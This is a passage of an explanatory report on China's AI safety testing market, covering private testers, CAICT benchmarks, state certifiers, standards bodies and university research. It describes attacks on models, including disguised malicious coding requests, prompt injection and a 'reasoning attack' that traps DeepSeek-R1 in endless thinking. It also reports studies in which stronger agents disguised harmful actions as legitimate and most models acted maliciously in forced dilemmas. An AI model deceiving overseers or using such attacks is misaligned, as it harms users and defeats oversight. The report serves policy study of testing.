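Firms a tier above the filing agents sell testing as an engineering service. The best known is probably RealAI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk lists its products as adversarial testing, robustness evaluation, content filtering, monitoring after launch and broader engineering to keep AI controllable. Adversarial testing looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, for example by asking Tansy for a lethal dose as part of a crime novel. Robustness evaluation checks whether a model still behaves well when the input changes slightly, such as when a drug name is misspelt or a question is in dialect. RealAI also helps clients through the CAC filing on request.

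According to ChinaTalk, the company often publishes high-quality papers on AI safety, and its services extend well beyond the filing test to interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), the moral views that models express, and scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It is unclear from this how much of the work customers pay for. ChinaTalk asked about customer numbers and got no answer.

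BotSmart (博特智能) focuses more closely on the regulator's concerns. It combines compliance services for AI-generated content with explicit tests of "ideological alignment", and it uses its own model to grade other models' answers. It also sells an AI pen that translates text and digitises handwriting.

Grading by machine is cheap, and the filing standard requires a software check alongside the human one. But the score depends on the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. If *p* is the true share of acceptable answers, *m* is the share of bad answers that the grader misses and *f* is the share of good answers that it wrongly marks as bad, the measured score is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m*. Suppose Tansy's true rate is 88%, and the grader misses a quarter of the bad answers and wrongly marks 1% of the good ones. The measured score is 0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.25, or about 90.1%, so a model that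 should fail would pass. These error rates are invented, and BotSmart's grader may do far better. The problem grows if the client also uses the grader to improve the model before the test, because this trains the model to give answers the grader accepts, including bad ones it misses. The human check reduces the error as long as the people doing it don't see the machine's grades first.

RealAI and BotSmart can each end up both preparing a client and assessing it. If RealAI supplies Tansy's content filter and later tests the filtered product, it has a reason to be lenient, because each bad answer that gets through is a failure of its own filter. If it tests the product before selling the filter, it has a reason to be harsh, because a worrying report helps to sell the filter. Nothing in ChinaTalk's account suggests that either firm has slanted a result, but a careful buyer would still buy the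 filter and the test from different companies.

A firm that earns part of its revenue from unrelated products, such as pens, would be hurt less by losing a testing client than one that sells only testing. But the extra revenue doesn't remove the conflict of interest in selling both tests and fixes for the problems they find.

### Technology companies that sell testing

Baidu, ByteDance and the games and internet company NetEase have built similar services, often by extending cybersecurity products they already sold, according to ChinaTalk. They have business customers, security engineers and long experience screening Chinese online content. Baidu and ByteDance are also among China's leading AI model developers.

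At least one developer appears to have bought more from these firms than the filing requires. ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has said publicly that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. The filing test does not measure these capabilities, so Zhipu must have had another reason, perhaps reputation, foreign customers or concern about the dangers themselves. ChinaTalk does not describe which dangerous capabilities NetEase tests for, how hard it tries to elicit them, or whether a result has ever delayed a release.

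ChinaTalk also reports that the developer SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI. This is weaker evidence of testing, because ChinaTalk does not specify whether the agreement covers an assessment of SenseTime's models or something else, such as joint research or sales.

Suppose Orrin, the maker of Tansy, hires the testing arm of a rival developer. This would be a third-party check under ISO/IEC's definitions, but it would hardly be impartial. The rival could benefit from a harsh report that holds back a competing product, or from a lenient one that keeps a paying client. If its cloud business also hosts Tansy, it would have more revenue to protect. The tester would also learn what Orrin is about to release and where it is weak. Orrin might sensibly offer only the public chatbot for testing and withhold its internal records, so the test would find less.

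The rival can reduce these problems by separating its testers from its model builders and letting the client check the separation. Accounting and law firms use such barriers, with mixed success. A tester with no model of its own, such as a pure security company, avoids these problems altogether.

A different conflict of interest arises when a customer has built on the tester's own model. If a pharmacy chain builds its chatbot on a Baidu model and then buys a safety test from Baidu, a bad result reflects on Baidu's own product. Much of what cloud companies call AI safety also concerns their own products. *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), a white paper from ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, puts regulatory compliance first among the risks of generative AI and then describes the safeguards in Volcano Engine's AI services. Customers may well want those safeguards, but the provider's account of them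 is a first-party claim.

### Writing the standard and selling the test

RealAI, Baidu and a NetEase subsidiary that serves businesses helped draft the filing standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in 2025. All three can sell services to companies that must meet it. BotSmart is not among the drafters.

Several clauses create work for firms with technical skill. Developers have to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on a particular input. They also have to audit the code they build on, sample every source of training data both before and after collecting it, and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. An agent who only writes documents can describe these checks but probably can't carry them out. The question bank has to cover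 every language the service supports, and suppliers can sell its monthly updates.

Having sellers on the committee doesn't mean they bent the standard. Backdoors are a real danger, and a committee without sellers might have asked for the same checks. Many of the other drafters were developers, who would have to pay for any requirements the sellers added. The strongest evidence against capture is that the final standard dropped the 2024 clause on commissioning a third party, which would have helped RealAI and NetEase most if they were using their seats to create a market for themselves.

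Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* names the current chair and four vice-chairs of the AI safety group at TC260, the standards committee, and all five come from public laboratories or state bodies rather than private sellers. That lowers the risk that private sellers will write rules for their own benefit, though state bodies that test AI have interests of their own.

The demand created by the stricter clauses also depends on enforcement. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the clauses are, given the fierce competition and quick turnover of models in the Chinese industry. A developer that expects officials to check only the answers to political questions may buy only a nominal backdoor inspection.

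### Demand that does not depend on charity

The best argument for these firms is that they have paying customers. ChinaTalk compares them with Western companies such as Holistic AI and Credo AI, which help businesses document risks and prepare for regulation, and Haize Labs and Patronus AI, which test models. According to ChinaTalk, the Western companies rely largely on customers who worry about liability, reputation or future rules, and philanthropists fund much of the deeper safety research. Chinese developers must pass a test before launching a public chatbot, so Chinese safety firms can sell even to developers that would prefer not to buy their services.

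Compulsory demand gives the firms an income that does not depend on donors, and it can pay for engineers who are also able to test for more serious risks than political errors. RealAI's papers on loss of control and Zhipu's use of NetEase suggest that this sometimes happens. But the demand covers only the tests the law requires. The filing test is mostly about content, so a firm that offers a thorough check for biological risks has to persuade clients to pay extra for it, much as a tester in the West does. ChinaTalk similarly warns against mistaking the Chinese market for a more ambitious safety culture.

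The sector has at least become large enough to attract regular attention. Concordia AI's 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China, which ChinaTalk considers the best survey of the field, includes a section on the sector called "Safety as a Service". Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026.

### How large the market is

BotSmart's estimate is much higher. In a white paper that ChinaTalk quotes, the company cites "industry data" to value China's AI safety market at more than ¥89 billion in 2024 and more than ¥113 billion in 2025, and says it could reach ¥242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk calls these figures inflated, and BotSmart, which sells to this market, has a strong incentive to make it look big.

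The figures are also inconsistent. BotSmart gives a compound growth rate of 22.3% a year, but growing from ¥89 billion in 2024 to ¥242 billion in 2028 requires about 28% a year. At 22.3%, the market would reach only about ¥199 billion by 2028. The stated rate would be about right over five years, so someone may have miscounted the years or combined figures from two different forecasts.

Filing help can account for almost none of BotSmart's ¥113 billion figure for 2025. If all 1,245 services on the national list at the end of October 2026 had bought help at ¥80,000, the highest price on Taobao, they would have spent about ¥100 million over the whole life of the system, less than a thousandth of that figure. Large companies may pay far more than a student start-up, and testing continues after filing, but even if this estimate were a hundred times too low, most of the ¥113 billion would remain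 unexplained.

*数据安全的“天”,塌了又塌?*, published by the trade publication 数据猿, put the combined 2025 revenue of 27 listed Chinese cybersecurity vendors at about ¥51.4 billion, up 5.5% on the year before. BotSmart's figure for the AI safety market is more than twice that total. The total leaves out unlisted firms and the security divisions of technology groups, and BotSmart may be counting many products that merely use AI. But its figure is very hard to believe if AI safety testing is defined narrowly.

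Eighteen of the 27 vendors lost money in 2025. Qi An Xin, which lost the most, blamed smaller customer budgets, delayed projects and fierce price competition, among other things. If AI testing faces the same price competition, clients will get cheaper tests, which tend to be less thorough.

### What could change demand

ChinaTalk also doubts BotSmart's assumption that regulation will keep creating demand. Many Chinese companies build on open models that have already passed through regulatory review, which lowers compliance costs for the companies that reuse them. The rapid growth in registrations supports this. But some companies that reuse a model still have to complete the full procedure. The Mercedes-Benz assistant, for example, went through the national filing even though it draws on Skylark, a model from ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary Douyin.

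ChinaTalk's other reason for doubt is that regulators have cared mainly about political and social content, and reacted little when leading Chinese models did badly on tests of more extreme risks. That may be changing. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. TC260's 2026 priorities include standards for the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and for assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is. The regulator's warning and the planned standards could each give testers more to sell, but neither obliges anyone to buy a test.

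AI agents are harder to test under the present system, because a bank of questions is a poor way to test software that makes payments or operates other programs. ChinaTalk guesses that the CAC will tighten liability and leave companies to solve the technical problem, as it did with content on online platforms. A developer that faces punishment for what its agent does after launch has a reason to pay someone to find faults beforehand, and a refund on a rejected filing would do little to help it.

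## CAICT and the other state testing bodies

Private firms share the Chinese market with state testing bodies. The most prominent in AI safety is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Developers do not need CAICT's approval to launch a chatbot, because the CAC runs the filing process. They enter CAICT's tests voluntarily, and CAICT both grades them and advises MIIT, which oversees their industry.

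### An institute of the industry ministry

CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of its services, describes the institute as a national think tank and a platform for industrial innovation and development. Between 2013 and 2021, CAICT took a leading part in helping to draft 17 national policy documents and 112 ministerial ones. The catalogue lists testing, certification and consulting services for governments and companies.

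CAICT reaches AI developers mainly through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group in which it has a leadership role. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says this role probably gives CAICT a lot of influence over Chinese AI companies. The study looked for Chinese bodies doing work like that of the British and American government AI safety institutes, and picked CAICT as the most promising counterpart for evaluations.

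CAICT runs its evaluations on a platform called Fangsheng, which checks models' answers for content such as gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks also appears to test whether a model appeals for rights of its own. A CAICT report on the platform prominently cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI might take over from humanity.

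### The AI Safety Benchmark

In April 2024 CAICT and the alliance launched the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests that they update in rounds. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*, the benchmark began with 400,000 Chinese prompts on subjects including cultural bias, users' psychological well-being, privacy, business secrets, lawfulness and political correctness. Other categories, such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", would be familiar to a Western safety researcher.

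By January 2026 the stock of test items had grown to more than a million, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. More than 30 organisations had joined CAICT in launching the benchmark. If any of them supplied questions and later submitted a model for testing, that organisation would already know part of the test. The tests use over 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

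The published results were much narrower than the benchmark. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, models' tendency to state falsehoods with confidence. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes results in which all 15 models hallucinated at a rate above 10%. CAICT's January report gives a rate above 30% for models that also handle images. Ding at first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected himself after finding that CAICT had also tested coding models in detail. Concordia AI still considers the results published in 2025 narrower than the 2024 framework.

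### One round, from invitation to certificate

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes that year's first round of evaluations. CAICT publishes a list of tests and invites companies to register. It tests the entries in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results.

The available tests included safety assessments of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms companies use to develop large models. Others measured how well AI agents automate security work and how much of a coding job an AI completes by itself. These last two measure ability more than safety, so "passed CAICT's AI safety assessment" could mean different things for different products.

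CAICT runs many such rounds, and not only on safety. CAICT (2026) invited suppliers and users of AI marketing and customer service platforms to sign up by 30 June for a "first batch" of capability assessments. In April, according to GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (2026), it opened another round for "skills", the add-ons that an AI agent uses for particular jobs. The test uses 15 indicators, divided into more than 70 items, to assess whether a skill runs reliably, stays under control when called and complies with the rules.

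It is unclear whether companies pay to enter the safety rounds. ChinAI's account of the 2026 call mentions no fee, but there may still be one. CAICT offers testing and certification as services, and institutes of this kind can depend heavily on earned income. China Academy of Industrial Internet (2026), the budget of another MIIT institute, projects that about 68% of its income for the year will come from operations and only 4% from that year's general state appropriation. Operating income can include public contracts as well as company fees, and CAICT's accounts may differ. CAICT might also waive a fee to attract more entrants.

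Companies keep some leverage over CAICT even when the test is free, because each decides whether to enter and CAICT needs entrants for its benchmark to matter. A developer can try similar questions on its own model first and skip the round if the answers are bad.

### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT's most informative published test is its July 2025 assessment of 15 open-source models that write or process code. Nine belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, four to Zhipu's GLM family and two to DeepSeek. Anyone can download and run open models without the developer's permission, so testers depend much less on developers for access than they do with closed models.

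To build the test, CAICT took code fragments from open-source projects, turned them into risky requests and disguised these with known attack methods. According to its January report, the dataset has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 attack methods.

Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes the results that CAICT published in full that November. The test used three kinds of task and covered both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware.

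| Task | What the model does | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes code from a description in words | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | Rewrites existing code | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explains or describes code | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less scope for misuse |

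The models refused less than 40% of the time under more advanced attacks. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

A success rate of 32.7% per attempt understates the danger from someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − 0.673ᵏ, or about 70% after three attempts and 86% after five. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses one request may refuse the next for the same reason. Measuring how much the models add to the threat would also require the success rate of non-experts working without them.

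CAICT published the ratings without saying which model received which rating. A software company that uses one of the nine Qwen models therefore knows that two of the 15 models are high-risk, but not whether its own is one of them. Any of the three developers can let customers assume the bad results were for another developer's models.

The anonymity is also unfair to the developers of the better models. If one developer made both high-risk models, the other two developers are still under suspicion. Even if both were Qwen models, seven of Alibaba's nine models did better, and Alibaba would benefit if readers knew that.

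The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took a different approach to publishing in its assessment of Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release (CAISI, 2026). CAISI named the model, called it probably the most capable open model at its release, and reported that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. CAISI does not need Zhipu to enrol next year. Its findings also deserve some scrutiny, because the American government competes with China in AI, but other people can check them because CAISI named the model and the model is public.

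### DeepSeek-R1 and the private reasoning of models

CAICT sometimes tests jointly with a company. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company that develops AI products, examined the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. ChinAI reports that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and that CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

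The finding matters because a filter that checks only the final answer would miss sensitive content in the reasoning. Suppose a customer asks the Chinese Tansy how much of a sedative would be fatal. The answer may be a polite refusal while the reasoning, which some services display, calculates the dose. An assessment that graded only final answers would pass the model. How worrying the 6% figure is depends on which questions CAICT and Ant asked and what counted as sensitive, since even reasoning that leads to a refusal has to mention the forbidden subject.

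This test named R1, while most of the models in CAICT's results are unnamed. But Ant has products that compete with R1 for some customers, and a test of one developer's model that CAICT runs with another developer needs more explanation than a test CAICT runs alone.

In the same CAICT report, the rate of harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output. The rate therefore tripled, which could mean a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% or from 20% to 60%. Without the starting rate or the model's name, a customer can do very little with this result.

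### Frontier risks enter the framework

In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It gave loss of control over self-aware general AI "medium-low" priority because it judged this extremely severe but unlikely soon, though it called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks by chatbots in some industries ranked higher, at medium. AI Safety in China called it surprising that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president had earlier stressed their importance.

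The same report found that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use similar methods but cover different subjects, with foreign tests focusing more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese tests more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own early prompts broadly fit this description of Chinese tests.

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. Concordia AI calls it the most comprehensive overhaul so far. The framework already covered content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. It now adds:

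- frontier safety, which includes a model's self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport;
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

In its first test results of 2026, CAICT found that agents running on a user's own device seldom produced harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. An agent can therefore look safe in a question-and-answer test and still delete someone's files when told to. Concordia AI noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only a subset of the new framework, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

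CAICT's January report describes current methods for identifying and testing AI risks as seriously inadequate, and says the industry has no authoritative, unified test system. Institutions use different methods, datasets and measures, so their results are hard to compare. CAICT attributes this partly to a shortage of joint work led by large companies and open to smaller ones. That explanation also supports the case for the kind of alliance CAICT runs.

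### Many roles in one institute

CAICT advises the ministry, drafts standards and hosts a safety pledge, and it may later examine developers it has already dealt with in those roles.

CAICT often works on standards for products that it also tests. Its CTTL Terminal Labs drafted an industry standard on the security of AI terminals (phones and other devices with AI built in). CAICT says it discussed the standard with device makers, chip designers, telecom operators and others at a meeting hosted by the video company Kuaishou. The 2026 round included a test of AI smartphones. CAICT is also leading an industry standard on how organisations manage AI risk. Wei Kai, a CAICT official, is a vice-chair of the new AI safety group at TC260.

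CAICT also works with developers on research. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of short factual questions about safety. Most of the team worked at Alibaba, and two members worked at CAICT. The paper appeared at a conference that opened in late July 2025, the same month CAICT rated nine Alibaba models. In its January report, CAICT also thanks Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others for their guidance and support. Such cooperation may well improve the tests, but it also gives CAICT's researchers colleagues at the companies whose models they grade.

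CAICT also has close ties to government ministries. ChinAI reports that one CAICT report on AI safety governance had four contributors, with affiliations to CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

In December 2024 CAICT drafted and published the **AI Safety Commitments** through the alliance. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, promising to act on risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research into frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing, and the alliance's website displays 43 examples, including how they organise their safety teams, conduct red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and respond to emergencies. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on AI agents.

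These disclosures are first-party claims. CAICT's report suggests that future tests, sandboxes and cooperation with third parties could verify them, which implies that such checks are not yet routine. CAICT would have a conflict of interest if it did the checking itself, because finding that signatories had broken their promises would damage a scheme it created. An outside laboratory with no part in the pledge would be better placed to check the claims.

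CAICT is also building a database of AI vulnerabilities, with rules for how security firms and independent hackers report flaws and how it values those flaws. With researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University, it disclosed and helped patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026. The alliance tested the security of cloud platforms that host the agent. This work gives CAICT technical experience that a pure policy institute would lack.

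### What voluntary testing gains and loses

The best argument for CAICT's arrangement is that it keeps producing tests. When ChinAI compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025, it called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates" and credited the alliance with getting companies to take part. A benchmark that nobody maintains soon becomes useless, because developers train on the old questions and attackers invent new methods.

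Anonymity probably encourages developers to take part. A developer that risked being publicly rated "high risk" would have good reason to refuse, and CAICT, unlike the CAC, could not compel it. Without naming developers, CAICT can still tell the whole industry that, for example, coding models refuse too few disguised attacks. Developers presumably learn their own scores and can fix the faults.

Customers get much less, because developers can advertise a good result with a certificate while a bad one may appear only as an anonymous entry in a table. Suppose that 20 coding models are on sale, ten good and ten bad, and that CAICT certifies every good model that enters and no bad ones. If nine good models enter, ten of the 11 models without a certificate (91%) are bad, so a buyer can reasonably avoid any uncertified model. If only three good models enter, ten of the 17 without a certificate (59%)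 are bad, which is only slightly above the 50% among all 20 models.

High participation would therefore make the certificates informative even if CAICT never named the models that failed. But buyers would need to know how many good models enter, and they can't learn that from a list of certificates. CAICT could help by publishing the names of everyone who entered, or by naming the failed models after giving their developers a few months to fix them.

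CAICT could carry on if Alibaba or DeepSeek stopped taking part in its tests, but it answers to a ministry that wants a strong Chinese AI industry, and it calls itself a platform for that industry's development. The state also has its own view of what counts as unsafe, as the prompts on political correctness show. There is no direct evidence that the ministry has suppressed a CAICT result, and CAICT did publish the two high-risk ratings. Still, these pressures are a reason to trust its unfavorable findings about Chinese models more than its favorable ones.

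### Other testers under the same ministry

At least two other MIIT bodies work on AI safety testing. One of them, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts in 2026 to help build a new benchmark, according to the South China Morning Post. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance, even though another institute of the same ministry had just overhauled its own.

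The new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software feeds a system large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to find failures. It will address 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the CAC's filing standard, so the centre has very likely borrowed the standard's list. Companies may therefore come to use the benchmark to practise for the filing. As with CAICT's benchmark, the companies that help to build it may later be tested on it.

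The China Software Testing Center, founded in 1990, is part of another MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). It has more than 600 staff and describes itself as an authoritative third party. Its brochure lists testing and certification alongside consulting, training, publicity and matching suppliers with buyers. This gives it a dual role, unless it refuses to both certify and promote the same client's product.

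### A public vulnerability test and a local centre

In 2025 a public vulnerability test examined 15 AI products from ten companies and found 281 flaws. The organisers named some of the firms, which is more than CAICT usually does and suggests that conditions in China do not force every tester to keep firms anonymous.

The total number of flaws is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how many people looked and for how long, and because it gives a trivial flaw the same weight as one that exposes every user's conversations. The organisers named only some of the companies, so readers have to guess about the rest. Still, a developer can repair a specific flaw and a second tester can confirm it, which makes this kind of result easier to check than a score on a secret question bank.

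Local governments are opening their own centres. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) reports that a centre opened on 1 March to test data and AI security, assess risks and develop standards. It will support a pilot zone for digital security in Beijing's Mentougou District and draw on the district's AI industry and computing power. The district's economy and information technology bureau, which made the announcement, presents the centre as a way to safeguard innovation and fill gaps in local security governance. A local laboratory may be quick and convenient for small companies, but a district that wants to attract AI companies has little to gain from becoming known for failing their systems in tests.

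### CNITSEC and the fee for checking the checkers

The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) is unusually open about its procedure and prices. Its *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026), a guide for applicants published in June, describes the centre as a national testing authority established with central approval and working under a central mandate. CNITSEC's new certificate covers companies that provide AI security services, not AI models, so it partly serves the purpose that accreditation serves elsewhere.

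The scheme has five levels, and the guide covers the lowest. An applicant should normally be an independent legal entity with relevant experience and at least four full-time registered information security professionals. None of its AI security projects may have failed the client's acceptance check in the past two years. It must also show ability in 12 areas, from checking a model's training environment to controlling the finished application's output.

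CNITSEC first reviews the applicant's paperwork. The applicant then signs a contract and pays. Assessors read its records, interview its staff and watch them use their tools, and a panel of experts reviews the assessors' conclusion. CNITSEC publishes the names of successful applicants on its website, on its WeChat account and in its own magazine. The process should take no more than six months, not counting delays for missing documents, contracts and payment.

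The company being assessed pays ¥36,000 for the certificate, of which ¥21,000 is for the assessment and ¥15,000 is for three years of annual fees. Because it pays before the assessment starts, CNITSEC does not have the Taobao agents' direct interest in a pass. It does have a weaker one, since renewal costs another ¥36,000 and only a company that passed can renew. The central mandate also covers consulting and development services and the certification of security professionals, so an applicant could therefore buy several services from CNITSEC.

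CNITSEC can warn a company that breaks the rules, set it a deadline to improve, or suspend or cancel its certificate. Companies can appeal to CNITSEC's own supervision department. A private tester that wants to keep its certificate therefore has something to lose by doing bad work, unlike most filing agents on Taobao.

### Who can stop a release

These bodies have less legal power than one might assume from their official names and government owners. Only the CAC can use the filing procedure to keep a public generative AI service off the market, and the agencies that reportedly test services on its behalf remain unnamed.

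| Body | Belongs to or supports | Work in AI safety | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central authorities | Filing test | No filing number, so no lawful public launch |
| CAICT | MIIT | Benchmark, voluntary rounds, certificates | No certificate; results mostly anonymous |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | MIIT | Benchmark in preparation | None yet |
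| China Software Testing Center | CCID, under MIIT | Testing, certification, consulting | The client may not get a certificate |
| CNITSEC | Central authorities | Certifies AI security service providers | Refusal, suspension or loss of its certificate |
| Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center | Mentougou District's pilot zone | Testing, risk assessment, standards | None announced |

CNITSEC's sanctions apply to its own certificates, so a sanctioned company can still sell security services unless a customer or another rule requires the certificate. CAICT's ratings have even less formal force. A "high risk" rating did not oblige any of the three developers to withdraw a model, and copies of an open model would have stayed in circulation even after a withdrawal.

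The institute still has informal power, because few companies would want to ignore a body that rates their models and helps draft the ministry's policies. A voluntary test can also become compulsory in practice if public bodies ask for the certificate in their tenders or a regulator adopts the test.

### The testers' seats on the standards committee

State testers now also have more influence over the national standards. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group devoted to AI safety. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled the subject along with others such as quantum computing.

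According to Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNITSEC, the national computer emergency team CNCERT and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The group's tasks include proposing a structured system of AI safety standards.

WG9 writes standards and does not test or punish anyone. But all five of its leaders come from bodies that test AI or respond to security failures, and some of those bodies charge for the work. A standard that calls for more testing would probably bring them more work. One vice-chair comes from CNITSEC, whose guide already treats national standards as a basis for judging applicants' technical ability, so CNITSEC will apply rules that the group writes. RealAI and Baidu helped to draft the filing standard, but unlike them, some state testers answer to ministries that can turn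 a recommended standard into one that companies are expected to follow.

### Recognising each other's results

At WG9's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou Bowen called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. With mutual recognition, a developer that had passed a test in Shanghai would not have to repeat it in London. Accreditors already have such agreements for laboratories that test ordinary products, and they save exporters a lot of duplicated work.

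The idea has some support outside the committee. In November 2025 an expert group under the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, observed that only a few countries took part in cross-border evaluations of frontier models. The group proposed shared testing tools and platforms within a UN-centred system. In July 2026 the China AI Safety and Development Association held a private meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

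The first obstacle to recognising results across borders is that tests are not comparable, as CAICT itself has complained. If two Chinese institutions cannot compare their scores, a British regulator can hardly accept either score in place of its own. The countries would have to agree on what to measure, how hard testers must try to break the model and how to judge the answers. They would also need a way to check each other's laboratories and a rule on publication, since a foreign government cannot recognise a result that doesn't identify the model.

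Political content is a bigger problem. No democratic government is likely to accept a score that rewards a model for refusing to criticise the Communist Party, and China will not accept a foreign test that doesn't check for such refusals. Recognition would therefore have to apply to particular risks rather than to "AI safety" as a whole.

Cyber misuse looks like the best place to start. CAICT has tested whether Chinese coding models help people write attack code, and CAISI has tested whether GLM-5.2 helps with exploits. Both governments have reason to fear such attacks, and either side can download an open model and repeat the other's tests. As a modest first step, both bodies could test the same open model with the same published method and compare the results, identifying the model by its real name. If the results differed, they would at least learn which part of the test to fix before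 asking anyone to rely on it.

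## Chinese universities and public laboratories as testers

Chinese universities and public laboratories often test open models, which they can do without asking the developer or a ministry. They also tend to name the models they test, which CAICT rarely does.

Universities can publish benchmarks for others to run, look for faults on their own initiative, run tests for a company or a state body, or found companies that sell tests. One professor may do several of these things at once. Academics sometimes help write the rules as well. For example, eight universities helped draft the filing standard.

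### University benchmarks

A team around Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai, has built a tool that generates safety tests for AI agents. In these tests, files, databases and software tools run as ordinary program code, while a language model writes the dialogue as the test runs. Concordia AI summarises the team's paper, *AutoControl Arena*, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

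If the Chinese Tansy became an agent that fills prescriptions, its stock list would be a real database, and a language model would play the impatient customer. If the language model also kept the stock list, it might still show a packet in stock after the last one had gone, and nobody could tell whether Tansy or the simulation had made the mistake.

The Fudan team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. This is a problem for testers who rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

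Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecom operator China Mobile tested ten frontier models in dilemmas where they could complete the task only by acting maliciously. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The researchers designed the scenarios to force this choice, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use.

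Academic benchmarks tend to become outdated quickly, because their questions are usually public and researchers earn more credit for creating a new benchmark than for updating an old one. A generator like Fudan's may help by producing new tests cheaply, although the language model's mistakes will carry over into the tests.

Universities and state laboratories are often hard to tell apart as testers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for frontier risks. Eight of its 21 authors list the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences as an affiliation, but 20 list the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The last author, Yi Zeng, lists five affiliations. Readers can't tell from the university's name alone whose budget or priorities lie behind such a test.

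### Finding faults unasked

A group at Peking University found that some harmless-looking questions kept DeepSeek-R1 reasoning until it ran out of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The group's paper, *Reasoning Attack*, describes prompts that make the model repeat itself and never produce the marker that ends its thinking. One demonstration uses a short Chinese phrase meaning "the distance between two paths in a tree", which sounds like computer science homework. The same prompts can work across R1's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. A company that chose one of these to save money could therefore have inherited the fault.

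Endless reasoning uses up computing power that other customers need. Suppose a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens and the service cuts every answer off at 32,000. If three requests in 100 trigger endless reasoning, the 100 requests use 193,000 tokens instead of 100,000, so a few hostile users can nearly double the load. The filing test would probably miss this fault, because it grades what a model writes, and a model can repeat itself without writing anything forbidden.

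The group needed no invitation because R1's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of attack on models that run as cloud services, where an attacker sees only the inputs and outputs. The team, which includes researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented the work at a security conference in San Diego. Publishing a fault in a famous product helps an academic's career.

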